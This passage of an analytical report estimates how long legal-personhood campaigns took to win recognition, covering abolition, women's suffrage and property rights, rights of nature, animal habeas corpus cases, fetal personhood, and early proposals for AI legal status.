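The table separates the first partial recognition in each place from the later law that extended it more fully or to the whole country. It leaves out the right to vote in local council elections, which often came earlier. It records rights as written in law, so it doesn't reflect their denial under Jim Crow.

For enslaved people and women, the median lag is about 23 years to partial recognition and 57 years to fuller recognition, compared with seven years to first adoption for the business forms. The gap between 23 and 57 years matters for any forecast that does not specify the degree of recognition.

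These medians cannot show how likely a campaign is to succeed, because all eight campaigns are famous successes. They also cover only three kinds of claim, and the campaigns borrowed from one another. If women's suffrage is counted as one international campaign that began at Seneca Falls, it took 33 years to win a law in the Isle of Man, 45 in New Zealand and 123 in Switzerland.

| Campaign | Clock starts | Partial recognition | Lag | Fuller recognition | Lag |
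|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition, Britain | Committee, 1787 | Abolition act, 1833 | 46 years | End of apprenticeship, 1838 | 51 years |
| Abolition, United States | Pennsylvania society, 1775 | Pennsylvania's gradual act, 1780 | 5 years | Thirteenth Amendment, 1865 | 90 years |
| Married women's property, New York | Herttell's bill, 1837 | Act of 1848 | 11 years | Act of 1860 | 23 years |
| Married women's property, England | Petitions, 1855 | Act of 1870 | 15 years | Act of 1882 | 27 years |
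| Women's vote, New Zealand | Müller's pamphlet, 1869 | Act of 1893 | 24 years | Same act | 24 years |
| Women's vote, Britain | Petition, 1866 | Act of 1918 | 52 years | Act of 1928 | 62 years |
| Women's vote, United States | Seneca Falls, 1848 | Wyoming Territory, 1869 | 21 years | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | 72 years |
| Women's vote, Switzerland | Public demands, 1880s | First cantons, 1959 | About 75 years | Federal vote, 1971 | About 85 years |

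## How long did rivers and ecosystems take?

A local law first gave ecosystems rights 34 years after the article that made the idea famous, and a national constitution first did so two years later. Since then, a forest, a river and a lagoon have each become a legal person within about seven years of someone proposing it.

### A property class, an article and a dissent

Around 1971 Christopher Stone told a property class at the University of Southern California that a river could have legal rights. McKeown recounts in *The Trees Are Still Standing* that the students thought he had gone too far. Stone then asked the library for a real case that might test the idea, and a librarian found one headed to the US Supreme Court.

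The Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued in 1969 to stop Disney from building a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a mountain valley in California. The club alleged harm only to the valley because it feared a court would consider the club's own losses smaller than Disney's. In April 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the club lacked standing, because it had not shown that the resort would harm the club or its members.

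Justice William Douglas dissented. He knew Stone's theory before the article came out, because Stone had hurried it into a law review for which Douglas was writing a preface. In his dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, Douglas argued that environmental objects should be able to sue for their own preservation, and that the case would be better named *Mineral King v. Morton*.

Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing*, set three tests for a holder of rights. It must be able to bring legal action, courts must take injury to it into account, and any remedy must benefit it. A polluted stream failed all three. In Stone's example, a polluter does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, but the landowners who sue lose only $3,000. If cleaning up would cost more than $3,000, the polluter can pay the landowners and keep polluting, and none of the money repairs the stream. Stone proposed letting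 courts appoint a guardian for the stream, as they do for people who can no longer manage their affairs. He expected resistance, because every earlier extension of rights had seemed "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. In a footnote, he suggested that readers might apply the analysis to animals, "humanoids" and computers.

The majority's reasoning may have held Stone's idea back more than the ruling itself did. The justices accepted that spoiling a landscape can injure the people who enjoy it, so the club needed only to say that its members used Mineral King. After that, American conservation groups could often get into court by finding a member who hiked in the threatened place, so they had less need for the place itself to be able to sue.

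Stone's article cites an earlier argument, a 1971 law review piece on whether nature has any right to life. Counting from that piece would add a year to the lag.

### The first laws

Tamaqua is a borough of about 7,000 people in Pennsylvania's coal country, where companies had been dumping sewage sludge in abandoned mine pits. Two boys elsewhere in the state had died after exposure to sludge, which alarmed residents. In September 2006 the borough banned companies from spreading sludge and declared ecosystems "persons" for the purpose of enforcing their civil rights (Tamaqua Borough 2006). Any resident may sue over damage to an ecosystem, and the damages go to the borough to restore it, so on paper the ordinance passes all of Stone's tests. The same section strips sludge companies of legal personhood within the borough.

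In Common Dreams (2021), a campaigner who helped to write the ordinance traced it to Stone's article and recalled that the mayor had to break a three–three tie. By the end of 2005 there had been no such law for 33 years, so the t/(T+t) rule would have given a 23 per cent chance of one in the next decade, but the ordinance passed in less than a year.

It is doubtful whether the ordinance would survive a serious legal challenge. East Brunswick Township, also in Pennsylvania, adopted a similar one in 2006, and a state court struck it down for conflicting with state law, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, a research database of such measures.

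Tamaqua's claim to be first also needs qualifying, because the Navajo Nation wrote the rights of animals, plants and the rest of creation into its code in 2002 (Kauffman 2024, *Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions*). The code treats these as natural rights that predate human law, so measuring a lag from Stone's article to 2002 would make little sense.

The date is firmer for Ecuador, where nearly two-thirds of voters approved a new constitution in September 2008. It gives nature the right to exist, to maintain and regenerate its cycles, and to be restored, and any person or community can ask the authorities to enforce these rights. Earth Law Center reports that Indigenous representatives and foreign environmental advocates helped to shape the text after President Rafael Correa convened an assembly to write it in 2007. Ecuador therefore took about a year to recognise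 these rights, and the 36-year lag is the time it took before a country was willing to adopt the idea.

Ecuador's courts have since enforced these rights repeatedly. In 2011, a court in Loja province ruled for the Vilcabamba River after road builders had dumped debris into it. Kauffman counted 58 Ecuadorian rulings on the rights of nature by August 2023, about half the world total. Judges have cancelled mining concessions and ordered polluters to pay for restoration, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court stopped mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. In August 2026, a lower court found that mining in the Ortega River basin had violated nature's rights, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Initiative Index*. But a petition to recognise Los Cedros as co-author of a song failed in 2025.

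In November 2025 voters in Ecuador rejected President Daniel Noboa's proposal for a new constitutional assembly, which could have removed nature's rights from the constitution.

### A forest and a river in New Zealand

New Zealand's laws came out of settlements between the Crown and Māori tribes over historical wrongs. The Tūhoe people wanted the Crown to return Te Urewera, a forested region that it had made into a national park. In 2010 the prime minister, John Key, ruled out giving them ownership. Negotiators then reached a compromise that neither side would own it. The Te Urewera Act 2014 made the land a legal person and set up a board to act for it, with a majority now appointed by Tūhoe. If the search for an alternative to ownership began in 2010, legal recognition took at most four years.

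The Whanganui River shows how hard it can be to choose a start date. Māori along the river were petitioning Parliament about it by the 1870s, and in 1938 they began a court case over the riverbed that lasted more than two decades. Counting from the petitions gives a lag of about 140 years. But the petitioners wanted the Crown to respect their own authority over the river, not to make the river a juristic person, which is a device of European law.

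In 2010 the legal scholars James Morris and Jacinta Ruru, building on Stone, proposed giving rivers legal personality as a way to recognise what they mean to Māori. The Crown and the Whanganui tribes agreed on the idea in 2012, and Parliament enacted it in March 2017, seven years after the proposal.

The shorter figure is the right one to compare with other cases, because it counts advocacy for the status the law eventually granted. Still, seven years understates the effort behind the river's recognition. Parliament acted quickly on the proposal partly because it offered a way out of a dispute that had lasted well over a century.

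The 2017 act defines the legal person as the whole river from the mountains to the sea, although *Putting the Rights of Nature on the Map* (Putzer, Lambooy and colleagues, 2022) describes its personhood as applying only to the riverbed. Two guardians speak for the river, one nominated by the tribes and the other by the Crown. The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, but not the water, and existing permits to use the water remained valid. Officials who make decisions about the river must take account of its status. The guardians seem to have relied more on consultation than on lawsuits, so judges have had little occasion to decide what the river can claim.

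In January 2025 Parliament voted unanimously to make a mountain, Taranaki Maunga, a legal person as well.

### The Mar Menor

The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon in south-eastern Spain. Fertiliser from nearby farms feeds algae that use up its oxygen, and in October 2019 tonnes of dead fish and crustaceans washed ashore. That year Teresa Vicente, a legal philosopher at the University of Murcia, proposed making the lagoon a legal person. Campaigners collected about 640,000 signatures, more than the 500,000 they needed to put a citizens' bill before the Spanish parliament. The law passed in September 2022, three years after the proposal.

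The law gives the lagoon the right to exist, to evolve naturally, and to be protected and restored. Committees that include officials, residents and scientists look after its interests, but anyone can go to court on its behalf. The lagoon therefore doesn't depend on two guardians to act, as the river in New Zealand does. However, people with very different aims can claim to speak for it.

The right-wing party Vox challenged the law, and Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024. On 20 May 2026 the lagoon appeared before a court in Cartagena as a victim and private prosecutor in a criminal case over pollution from industrial farming. Spanish law lets victims prosecute alongside the state, so the lagoon's lawyers could press the case themselves. Its status is less useful abroad. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the lagoon's representatives unsuccessfully asked Switzerland's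 Federal Office of Justice for environmental information in its name in 2025.

### The Ganges and the Hindu deities

India had its own model, much older than Stone's article. Since the nineteenth century, courts there have treated a Hindu deity, embodied in a consecrated idol, as a juristic person. The deity can own a temple's land and sue to protect it, while a human manager handles its affairs. This arrangement keeps worshippers' gifts separate from the manager's own property. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India, confirmed that an idol could sue and be sued.

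In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state, extended this reasoning to the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna, which Hindus regard as sacred. It declared both rivers legal persons and named three officials to act as their parents. Ten days later it did the same for the glaciers that feed them. Putzer and colleagues found that the glacier judgment was the only measure in their database that gave a part of nature rights equivalent to those of humans.

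The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers flow through several other states and asking whether the families of flood victims could now sue its officials for damages. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling on the rivers in July 2017, less than four months after the High Court made it. Because the ruling never became final, it doesn't count as recognition here, although the Ganges still appears in many lists of rivers with rights.

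In 2019 the Supreme Court awarded a disputed site in Ayodhya to the infant deity Ram Lalla but refused to treat the land itself as a juristic person. A river that is also a goddess falls somewhere between these two cases. In July 2026 the Madras High Court recognised the Thamirabarani River in southern India as a person because "She is a deity". That argument may fare better on appeal than the one for the Ganges if the judges have made it clearer who must pay for what, but the Ganges case is a reason to wait before counting the Thamirabarani as a recognised rights-holder.

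### American bans

In the United States, most campaigners have tried to pass local laws. Kauffman explains that partisan gridlock made state and national laws look unattainable, whereas towns could vote on a particular source of pollution. But states can override local laws. Courts had overturned twelve rights-of-nature measures worldwide by August 2023, ten of them in the United States, and no American court had upheld a local measure challenged for conflicting with higher law.

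Voters in Toledo, Ohio, adopted a Lake Erie Bill of Rights in February 2019, less than five years after toxic algae had made the city's tap water undrinkable. A farm sued the next day. In July the state legislature used its budget bill to deny nature and ecosystems standing in Ohio's main trial courts. In February 2020 a federal judge struck down Toledo's law because it was too vague.

Florida acted sooner, barring local governments in June 2020 from recognising rights of nature while campaigners in Orange County were still preparing for a vote on the rights of local waters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *'Dramatic' Global Rise in Laws Defending Rights of Nature*. Nearly 90 per cent of the county's voters approved the measure that November anyway. Campaigners then sued in the name of a lake and other waters to stop a housing development, but a judge dismissed the case in 2022 because of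 the state ban.

Ohio's law responded to a status that voters had already granted. Florida's is closer to a pre-emptive ban, at least for Orange County. Some other states have since barred personhood for nature, animals and AI in a single statute. Local campaigns continued elsewhere despite the bans, and Ojai in California adopted a rights-of-nature ordinance in 2024.

### How many of these laws are binding?

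The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's most recent total is 599 initiatives in 56 countries. This is a poor measure of how many parts of nature have rights, because it covers ecological law in general, including laws against ecocide and a Beninese law on sacred forests. Alex Putzer and Climate Cartographics used the Monitor's data to map initiatives on rights of nature alone. Their map, published by the Rotterdam architecture biennale IABR, covers 495 initiatives in 40 countries and territories between 2006 and 2024. Putzer and colleagues had found 409 by mid-2021, of which 65 per cent had passed.

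Even the narrower counts include much that is not legally binding. Putzer and colleagues counted a Declaration of the Rights of the Moon, and Kauffman counted rulings by citizen tribunals, which campaigners set up. One such tribunal issued a judgment on Mexico's Tren Maya railway in September 2025 (Global Alliance for the Rights of Nature, 2025), but no government has to obey it.

None of these sources gives the share of initiatives that are binding, but Kauffman's figures set a rough upper limit. Of 353 initiatives recorded by August 2023, 229 had won approval. Twenty-six of those were international documents, which are usually only recommendations. The remaining 203 are 58 per cent of the total, but they include some domestic declarations and policies, so a reasonable guess is that about half of all recorded initiatives are binding.

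Kauffman reports a more encouraging approval rate of 77 per cent among the 297 initiatives that had reached a decision. The rate was 62 per cent for American initiatives and about 85 per cent for those in other countries.

Success rates like these depend heavily on what counts as one initiative. Youngstown, Ohio, voted down rights of nature nine times between 2013 and 2018, and Putzer and colleagues recorded the nine votes as a single initiative. They recorded five very similar measures in Blaine Township, Pennsylvania, as five successes because each went through its own process. Counting this way makes success look more common. Most of Ecuador's entries are court rulings that apply the same constitution, so they are not independent successes either.

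An approved law may also have little effect. A third of the initiatives that Putzer and colleagues examined did not specify who would represent nature, so they did not meet Stone's first test. Some American communities that the team contacted did not know they had adopted such an initiative.

The reasons given for these laws have less to do with nature's own interests than the name "rights of nature" suggests. About 41 per cent of the documents expressed opposition to corporations or capitalism, and 39 per cent appealed to a human right to a healthy environment. Putzer and colleagues suggest this may be "anthropocentrism in disguise", though they think it is too early to conclude that. If it is, rights of nature belong at least partly to the instrumental route, and their short recent lags are weaker evidence of how quickly legislatures accept that a non-human entity matters for its own sake.

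The total number of initiatives doubled between 2011 and 2016 and again by 2021, growth that Kauffman describes as exponential. By his yearly count, though, new initiatives peaked at 41 in 2019 and fell to 27 in 2022. Researchers may not have found all the recent ones yet. If the slowdown is real, a forecaster who extended the earlier doubling would expect far too many new laws.

### First laws and later ones

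The table suggests that forecasts of the first recognition anywhere need a much longer lag than forecasts of the next country to copy it. However, the table exaggerates the contrast because its later cases are well-known successes. Chilean voters rejected a constitution that included rights of nature in 2022, and nobody knows how many proposals never reached a vote. The later campaigns also started with a specific place in trouble and a legislature that could act on it, whereas Stone's article had neither a bill nor an organised campaign behind it.

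| Entity | Clock starts | Binding recognition | Lag | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems, first local law | Stone's article, 1972 | Tamaqua, 2006 | 34 years | State court struck down a similar ordinance nearby |
| Nature, first national constitution | Stone's article, 1972 | Ecuador, 2008 | 36 years | Dozens of court rulings |
| Te Urewera, New Zealand | Crown rules out Tūhoe ownership, 2010 | Act of 2014 | At most 4 years | In force |
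| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Māori petitions, 1870s | Act of 2017 | About 140 years | In force |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Proposal for legal personality, 2010 | Act of 2017 | 7 years | In force |
| Mar Menor, Spain | Vicente's proposal, 2019 | Law of 2022 | 3 years | Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024 |
| Ganges and Yamuna, India | High Court ruling, 2017 | None final | 9+ years | Supreme Court stayed the ruling within four months |

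## How long have the animal and fetal personhood campaigns lasted?

Lawyers have been asking American courts to free captive chimpanzees and elephants for 13 years, and no court has freed one. Fifty-three years ago, members of Congress first proposed a constitutional amendment to protect fetuses as persons, but no such amendment has passed. Yet an Argentine judge has declared a chimpanzee a legal person, and Georgia's statutes define a fetus as one. Whether either campaign has succeeded therefore depends on which level of legal status one counts. Comparing their speed does not require a view on whether animals or fetuses should be persons.

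### Protecting animals

In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham looked forward to a day when animals "may acquire those rights" that only tyranny had withheld from them. He argued that what mattered was whether they could suffer. Thirty-three years later, in 1822, Parliament passed an act that let magistrates fine people for cruelly beating horses, sheep and cattle. The Commons had narrowly rejected a bill against bull-baiting in 1800, so the lag is 22 years if counted from the first bill. Both figures are for Britain only, as the Massachusetts Bay colony had already banned cruelty to domestic animals in 1641.

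The 1822 act is at level 2 because it put a duty on the carter but gave the horse no claim of its own. If the campaign's aim was protection, it succeeded in Britain two centuries ago. Bentham, however, had written of rights that animals would acquire, and if that was the aim, the British campaign has gone 237 years without success.

### From the Great Ape Project to the elephants

Modern campaigners made a narrower demand. In 1993 the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer published *The Great Ape Project*, which launched a campaign of the same name. The book called for great apes to have enforceable rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture. A committee of the Spanish parliament endorsed the project in a non-binding resolution in 2008. When the same parliament made the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person in 2022, Spain's captive apes still had no rights of their own.

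The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American non-profit, took a similar demand to court in December 2013. It asked New York judges, on behalf of several chimpanzees, for writs of habeas corpus, which make a jailer justify holding a prisoner. One of the chimpanzees, Tommy, lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot. According to *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026), the group argued that holding the chimpanzees at all was unlawful, and did not allege cruelty or ask for better conditions. That made the lawsuits a fairly clean test of whether an animal can hold a right, separate from whether it is treated well.

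In April 2015 a judge signed an order headed "writ of habeas corpus" in a case about two laboratory chimpanzees, and the group that brought the case announced that the chimpanzees had become legal persons. The judge struck out the phrase the next day and later ruled against the group.

The best-known case concerned Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. New York's highest court ruled against her by five votes to two in June 2022, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (DiFiore 2022, majority opinion). In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), all six participating justices of the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a petition for five elderly elephants and observed that courts had denied every such petition by the Nonhuman Rights Project.

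The defeats have continued. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026) is a one-sentence order refusing to hear an appeal on behalf of seven chimpanzees. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented because she thought the case raised new questions worth considering, according to WEMU's *Michigan Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in U.P. zoo* (2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider in August. In October, a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected a case brought on behalf of five elephants from the Pittsburgh Zoo.

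These votes show no clear trend in the animals' favour. Two of seven judges in New York and none of six in Colorado would have let the claim proceed, and one of seven in Michigan wanted to hear the appeal. British abolitionists, by contrast, were losing by only a handful of votes a decade before they won.

Hawaii could still break the pattern. On 9 November 2026, its Supreme Court heard argument about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, after lower courts had rejected a 2023 petition. The group wants the court to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). This report would count a win as recognition, even if the elephants then lost the hearing, because a court would have to consider their claim. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

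The t/(T+t) rule gives a 43 per cent chance that an American court will accept such a claim within the next ten years if we count from the first New York lawsuit, and a 23 per cent chance if we count from 1993. The run of lopsided defeats is a reason to prefer the lower figure, although campaigners need to win in only one of the fifty states.

### Why the courts refused

Some courts have relied mainly on the wording of a statute. Colorado's habeas law is open to "any person", and the state's general definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other legal entities. The justices thought the legislature would have said so if it had wanted to include elephants. In Pennsylvania, Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, was blunter, describing the elephants as chattels, or movable property, that had no right to habeas corpus.

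The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) objected that Colorado's court had wrongly let the legislature limit habeas corpus, which comes from judge-made common law. The objection has some force in New York, where even the majority in Happy's case accepted that courts decide how far the writ extends. It is weaker in Colorado, where the justices added that they would have reached the same result under the common law.

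DiFiore relied more on duties, as a New York appeals court had when it ruled against Tommy in 2014. She wrote that animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively". The word "collectively" allows the majority to count babies as rights-holders, because babies cannot bear duties either but belong to a species that can. Fahey, a retired judge of the same court, thinks the right to liberty should instead depend on the individual's own characteristics, particularly its autonomy. Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented in Happy's case, thought the majority had confused the ability to confer rights with the ability to hold them, since humans can grant rights to elephants even though elephants cannot grant rights to humans.

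Wilson and the other dissenter, Jenny Rivera, also pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law classed as property. DiFiore called this an "odious comparison". Rivera answered that nobody was equating enslaved people with elephants. Her point was only that the writ had been available to people the law did not treat as full persons.

A more technical objection was that habeas corpus in New York normally leads to immediate release, whereas Happy's lawyers wanted to move her to a sanctuary. But courts have also used the writ to transfer custody, and Wilson cited a case in which a child went from her father to another guardian.

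The majority resisted in large part because it worried about the consequences. DiFiore predicted trouble for farming, medical research and pet ownership, and asked what would happen to pigs and chickens, which people often confine far more tightly than zoo elephants. Michigan's Court of Appeals thought an exception for intelligent animals had "no natural stopping point", as quoted in CBS News' *Chimpanzees don't have human rights, must stay in Michigan zoo, court rules*. Wilson would weigh the value of captivity to the zoo and society against the value of release to the animal. Rivera would ask whether the animal is autonomous. A pig farmer couldn't tell in advance from either test whether the farm was lawful, so the majority seems right on this point, at least as a reason to leave the question to a legislature.

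Earlier animal protection laws did not help Happy and may have hurt her case. DiFiore cited New York's laws against cruelty, ivory sales and the use of elephants in entertainment as evidence that the legislature regarded animals as distinct from persons. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating a level 2 law as a step towards level 3.

### Cecilia and Estrellita

Two Latin American rulings, by contrast, recognised animals as having legal rights. In November 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in the city's zoo. The judge declared Cecilia a "non-human legal person" and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the following year. Nobody appealed, so the ruling is final and counts as recognition, 23 years after the Great Ape Project began. But it covered only one chimpanzee and came from a trial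 court, whose decisions do not bind other Argentine judges.

Estrellita was a woolly monkey that a librarian in Ecuador had kept at home for 18 years. Officials seized her in 2019 and moved her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian petitioned for habeas corpus to get her back. In January 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court rejected the petition but ruled that individual wild animals can hold rights under the constitution's provisions on nature. It found that taking Estrellita from the forest had violated her rights, as had moving her without considering her needs.

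The Estrellita ruling has much greater legal force than Cecilia's because it binds other Ecuadorian courts. It also depends on a constitution that already gave nature rights, so the campaign that began with Stone's article contributed at least as much to it as the Great Ape Project did. Courts in countries without such a provision have less legal basis for a similar ruling.

Two Indian high courts made the broadest declarations. In 2018 and 2019, benches that included Rajiv Sharma, one of the judges who had declared the Ganges a person, declared all animals legal persons. Farming in the two states seems to have carried on much as before, although the rulings, taken literally, made all farm animals there rights-holders. In 2023 India's Supreme Court upheld state laws permitting bull-taming contests and found no precedent for giving animals fundamental rights. 2018 is therefore a poor date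 for the general recognition of animals as rights-holders.

### Fetal personhood in the United States

Supporters of fetal personhood believe that embryos and fetuses are human beings whom the law wrongly leaves out. Opponents believe that legal personhood for the fetus would take rights away from pregnant women. Zoos and farmers oppose the animal campaigns, but recognising a fetus as a person directly affects another person's rights in almost every case.

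Supporters of fetal personhood went to court before they went to Congress. In 1971 Robert Byrn, a law professor, became the legal guardian of a class of fetuses to challenge New York's liberal abortion law. The state's highest court ruled against him in 1972, holding that the legislature should generally decide who is a legal person. Fifty years later, Chief Judge DiFiore cited that decision in ruling against Happy the elephant.

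In January 1973 the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* and held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment does not include the unborn. Eight days later, Representative Lawrence Hogan of Maryland proposed a constitutional amendment to protect human beings from the moment of conception. Amendments need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and no personhood amendment has come close. Even an amendment that would only have let legislatures restrict abortion fell 18 votes short in a final Senate vote in 1983.

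Campaigners did better in the states. In 1986 Missouri declared by statute that life begins at conception and required courts to give unborn children the same rights as other persons, as far as the US Constitution allowed. The US Supreme Court let that provision stand in 1989 because nobody had yet used it to restrict abortion. In 1995 Missouri's highest court relied on it to let parents sue over the death of a fetus too young to survive outside the womb. Even this ruling extended older law. A Minnesota court had allowed such a claim for a more developed fetus in 1949, long before the campaign began.

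Voters were much less willing to adopt a general rule. Coloradans rejected personhood measures in 2008, 2010 and 2014, with 73, 71 and 65 per cent against. In Mississippi, where opposition to abortion is strong, 58 per cent voted no in 2011, after a campaign that raised concerns about contraception and in vitro fertilisation (IVF). North Dakota's voters rejected a similar measure in 2014 by almost two to one. Many people who want to restrict abortion evidently do not want every consequence of personhood.

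Georgia's legislature went further than these voters. Its 2019 statute defines a "natural person" to include an unborn child at any stage of development in the womb. Once a heartbeat is detectable, the fetus counts in official population figures and its parents can claim it as a dependant for state tax. Federal courts blocked the law until July 2022, the month after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The statute uses the wording of level 5 but gives less complete protection. It allows abortion until a heartbeat is detectable, at about six weeks, which would be hard to reconcile with giving a fetus every protection that a child has after birth.

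In 2020 a patient at an Alabama hospital wandered into a fertility clinic's storage area, picked up some frozen embryos and dropped them. The parents sued under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of a child. In February 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled that "child" in that law includes embryos outside the womb. The justices relied partly on a 2018 amendment to the state constitution, which declared support for the rights of unborn children and had looked largely symbolic when voters approved it.

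Several clinics suspended IVF after the ruling. Within three weeks the legislature gave IVF providers immunity from such claims, without changing the definition of a child. The ruling made embryos less like ordinary legal persons than the headlines suggested, since the parents sue and receive any damages.

Whether a fetus has rights is still unsettled nationally. The Supreme Court took no view on the question in *Dobbs*, and later in 2022 it declined to hear a case that raised it. The state laws have still affected behaviour. *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws’ Unknowns* (Weinstock, 2026) describes a couple who had nine embryos destroyed in 2022 because they feared liability if the embryos were damaged in transit through states with such laws.

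Litigants are still trying to win legal personhood for embryos. Rinkunas (2026), in *Arizona Man Appeals $67,000 Award Over Ex-Wife's Abortion*, reports that a man who won damages over an abortion is appealing because the judge did not declare the eight-week embryo a person. His lawyer said a win would disrupt reproductive rights in Arizona.

In Ireland, a similar campaign succeeded quickly, but its success was later reversed. The Pro-Life Amendment Campaign began in 1981 and won first recognition two years later, in 1983, when voters added the right to life of the unborn to the constitution. Voters repealed the amendment in 2018.

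### Minimum lags

The table uses the date a statute took effect and starts the American fetal campaign in 1973. Starting that campaign with Byrn's lawsuit would add two years to each of its lags.

| Status | Level | Clock starts | First binding law or final ruling | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals protected from cruelty, Britain | 2 | Bentham, 1789 | Act of 1822 | 33 years |
| An individual ape holds a right, any country | 3 | Great Ape Project, 1993 | Cecilia, Argentina, 2016 | 23 years |
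| A country's highest constitutional court recognises animals' rights | 3 | Great Ape Project, 1993 | Estrellita, Ecuador, 2022 | 29 years |
| An animal can claim liberty, United States | 3 | First New York lawsuit, 2013 | None | 13+ years |
| Great apes' rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture in national law | Close to 5 | Great Ape Project, 1993 | None | 33+ years |
| State law acknowledges rights of the fetus, United States | 3 | Hogan's amendment, 1973 | Missouri, 1989 | 16 years |
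| State law defines the fetus as a natural person | 5 in wording | Hogan's amendment, 1973 | Georgia, 2022 | 49 years |
| Wrongful-death law covers embryos outside the womb | 2 or 3 | Hogan's amendment, 1973 | Alabama, 2024 | 51 years |
| Fetus is a person under the US Constitution | 5 | Hogan's amendment, 1973 | None | 53+ years |

Neither campaign looks unusually slow to win partial recognition. Cecilia's ruling took 23 years and Missouri's statute 16, while the median for enslaved people and women was about 23. But the campaigns' larger aims are further from success than these figures suggest. If great ape rights in national law and fetal personhood under the US Constitution are added to the eight earlier campaigns as censored cases (ones that have not yet succeeded), the median wait for fuller recognition rises only from about 57 years to 62, because those eight all succeeded.

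## How far has AI come since legal status was first proposed for it?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed civil rights for robots in 1964. Sixty-two years later, no legislature or court has given an AI system a right of its own, and four American states have passed laws to prevent it. Delaware's draft bill for companies managed by AI agents comes closest, but it would give the rights to the company rather than the AI.

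### Choosing a start date

Putnam's essay, *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?*, was mainly about the mind–body problem. He imagined robots psychologically identical to humans and argued that no discovery could settle whether they were conscious, so we would have to decide how to treat them. He preferred to call them conscious, because discriminating against them for having hard body parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. He did not propose a law or say what rights a robot should have.

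In *Frankenstein Unbound* (1981), the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig went through the legal categories that courts might apply to an intelligent machine that caused harm, including a defective product, a dangerous animal, a slave, a child and an agent acting for someone else. Most of these would make a human pay, so the article was as much about liability as about rights. In *The Legal Rights of Robots* (1985), Robert Freitas told law students that if we give intelligent machines rights, we will also have to hold them responsible for their errors.

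Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners for Hawaii's courts, came closer to advocating rights for robots in *The Rights of Robots* (1988). They drew on Stone's argument about trees, and on Asian and Indigenous traditions that see life in things Westerners consider inanimate. They argued that robot rights sound absurd partly because of Western assumptions about what is alive.

Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) is the most careful of the early works. Solum first asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not compensate the beneficiaries if it broke its duties, and Solum thought insurance might solve that. Another was that it would lack the judgement to handle a situation the trust's terms did not cover. He then imagined an AI that claimed constitutional rights for its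 own sake. He thought we would have good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved like one and cognitive science gave no reason to dismiss the behaviour as fakery. The trustee case belongs to the instrumental route and the constitutional claim to the moral route. Solum offered both as thought experiments, not as proposals to change the law in 1992.

| Clock starts | First step | Wait so far |
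|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Putnam on civil rights for robots | 62+ years |
| 1972 | Stone's footnote on computers | 54+ years |
| 1981 | Lehman-Wilzig on legal categories for AI | 45+ years |
| 1985 | Freitas on rights and responsibilities | 41+ years |
| 1988 | McNally and Inayatullah on robot rights | 38+ years |
| 1992 | Solum on trustees and constitutional rights | 34+ years |
| 2017 | European Parliament's resolution | 9+ years |

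The first published argument dates, strictly, from 1964, but 1981 seems a fairer starting point for comparison with rivers, since Lehman-Wilzig, like Stone, wrote about what courts could actually do. If we start instead from the first organised campaign, bill or lawsuit, the best candidate is 2017. An American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots had a website from 1999, but it does not seem to have put a proposal to any legislature.

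Hardly anyone asked legislatures to recognise AI between 1981 and 2017, so those 36 years are weak evidence of resistance. British abolitionists, by contrast, lost eleven times in Parliament in 15 years.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on civil law rules for robots. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had led the work on it. Her committee was worried that people injured by a robot that learns from experience could go uncompensated, because they might struggle to prove that the manufacturer or the owner did anything wrong.

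The resolution asked the European Commission to consider six options when assessing future legislation. Most were about insurance, compensation funds and a register of robots. The sixth was to create, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This would have been a level 4 status. The resolution presented it as a way to handle liability and did not suggest that robots deserved it.

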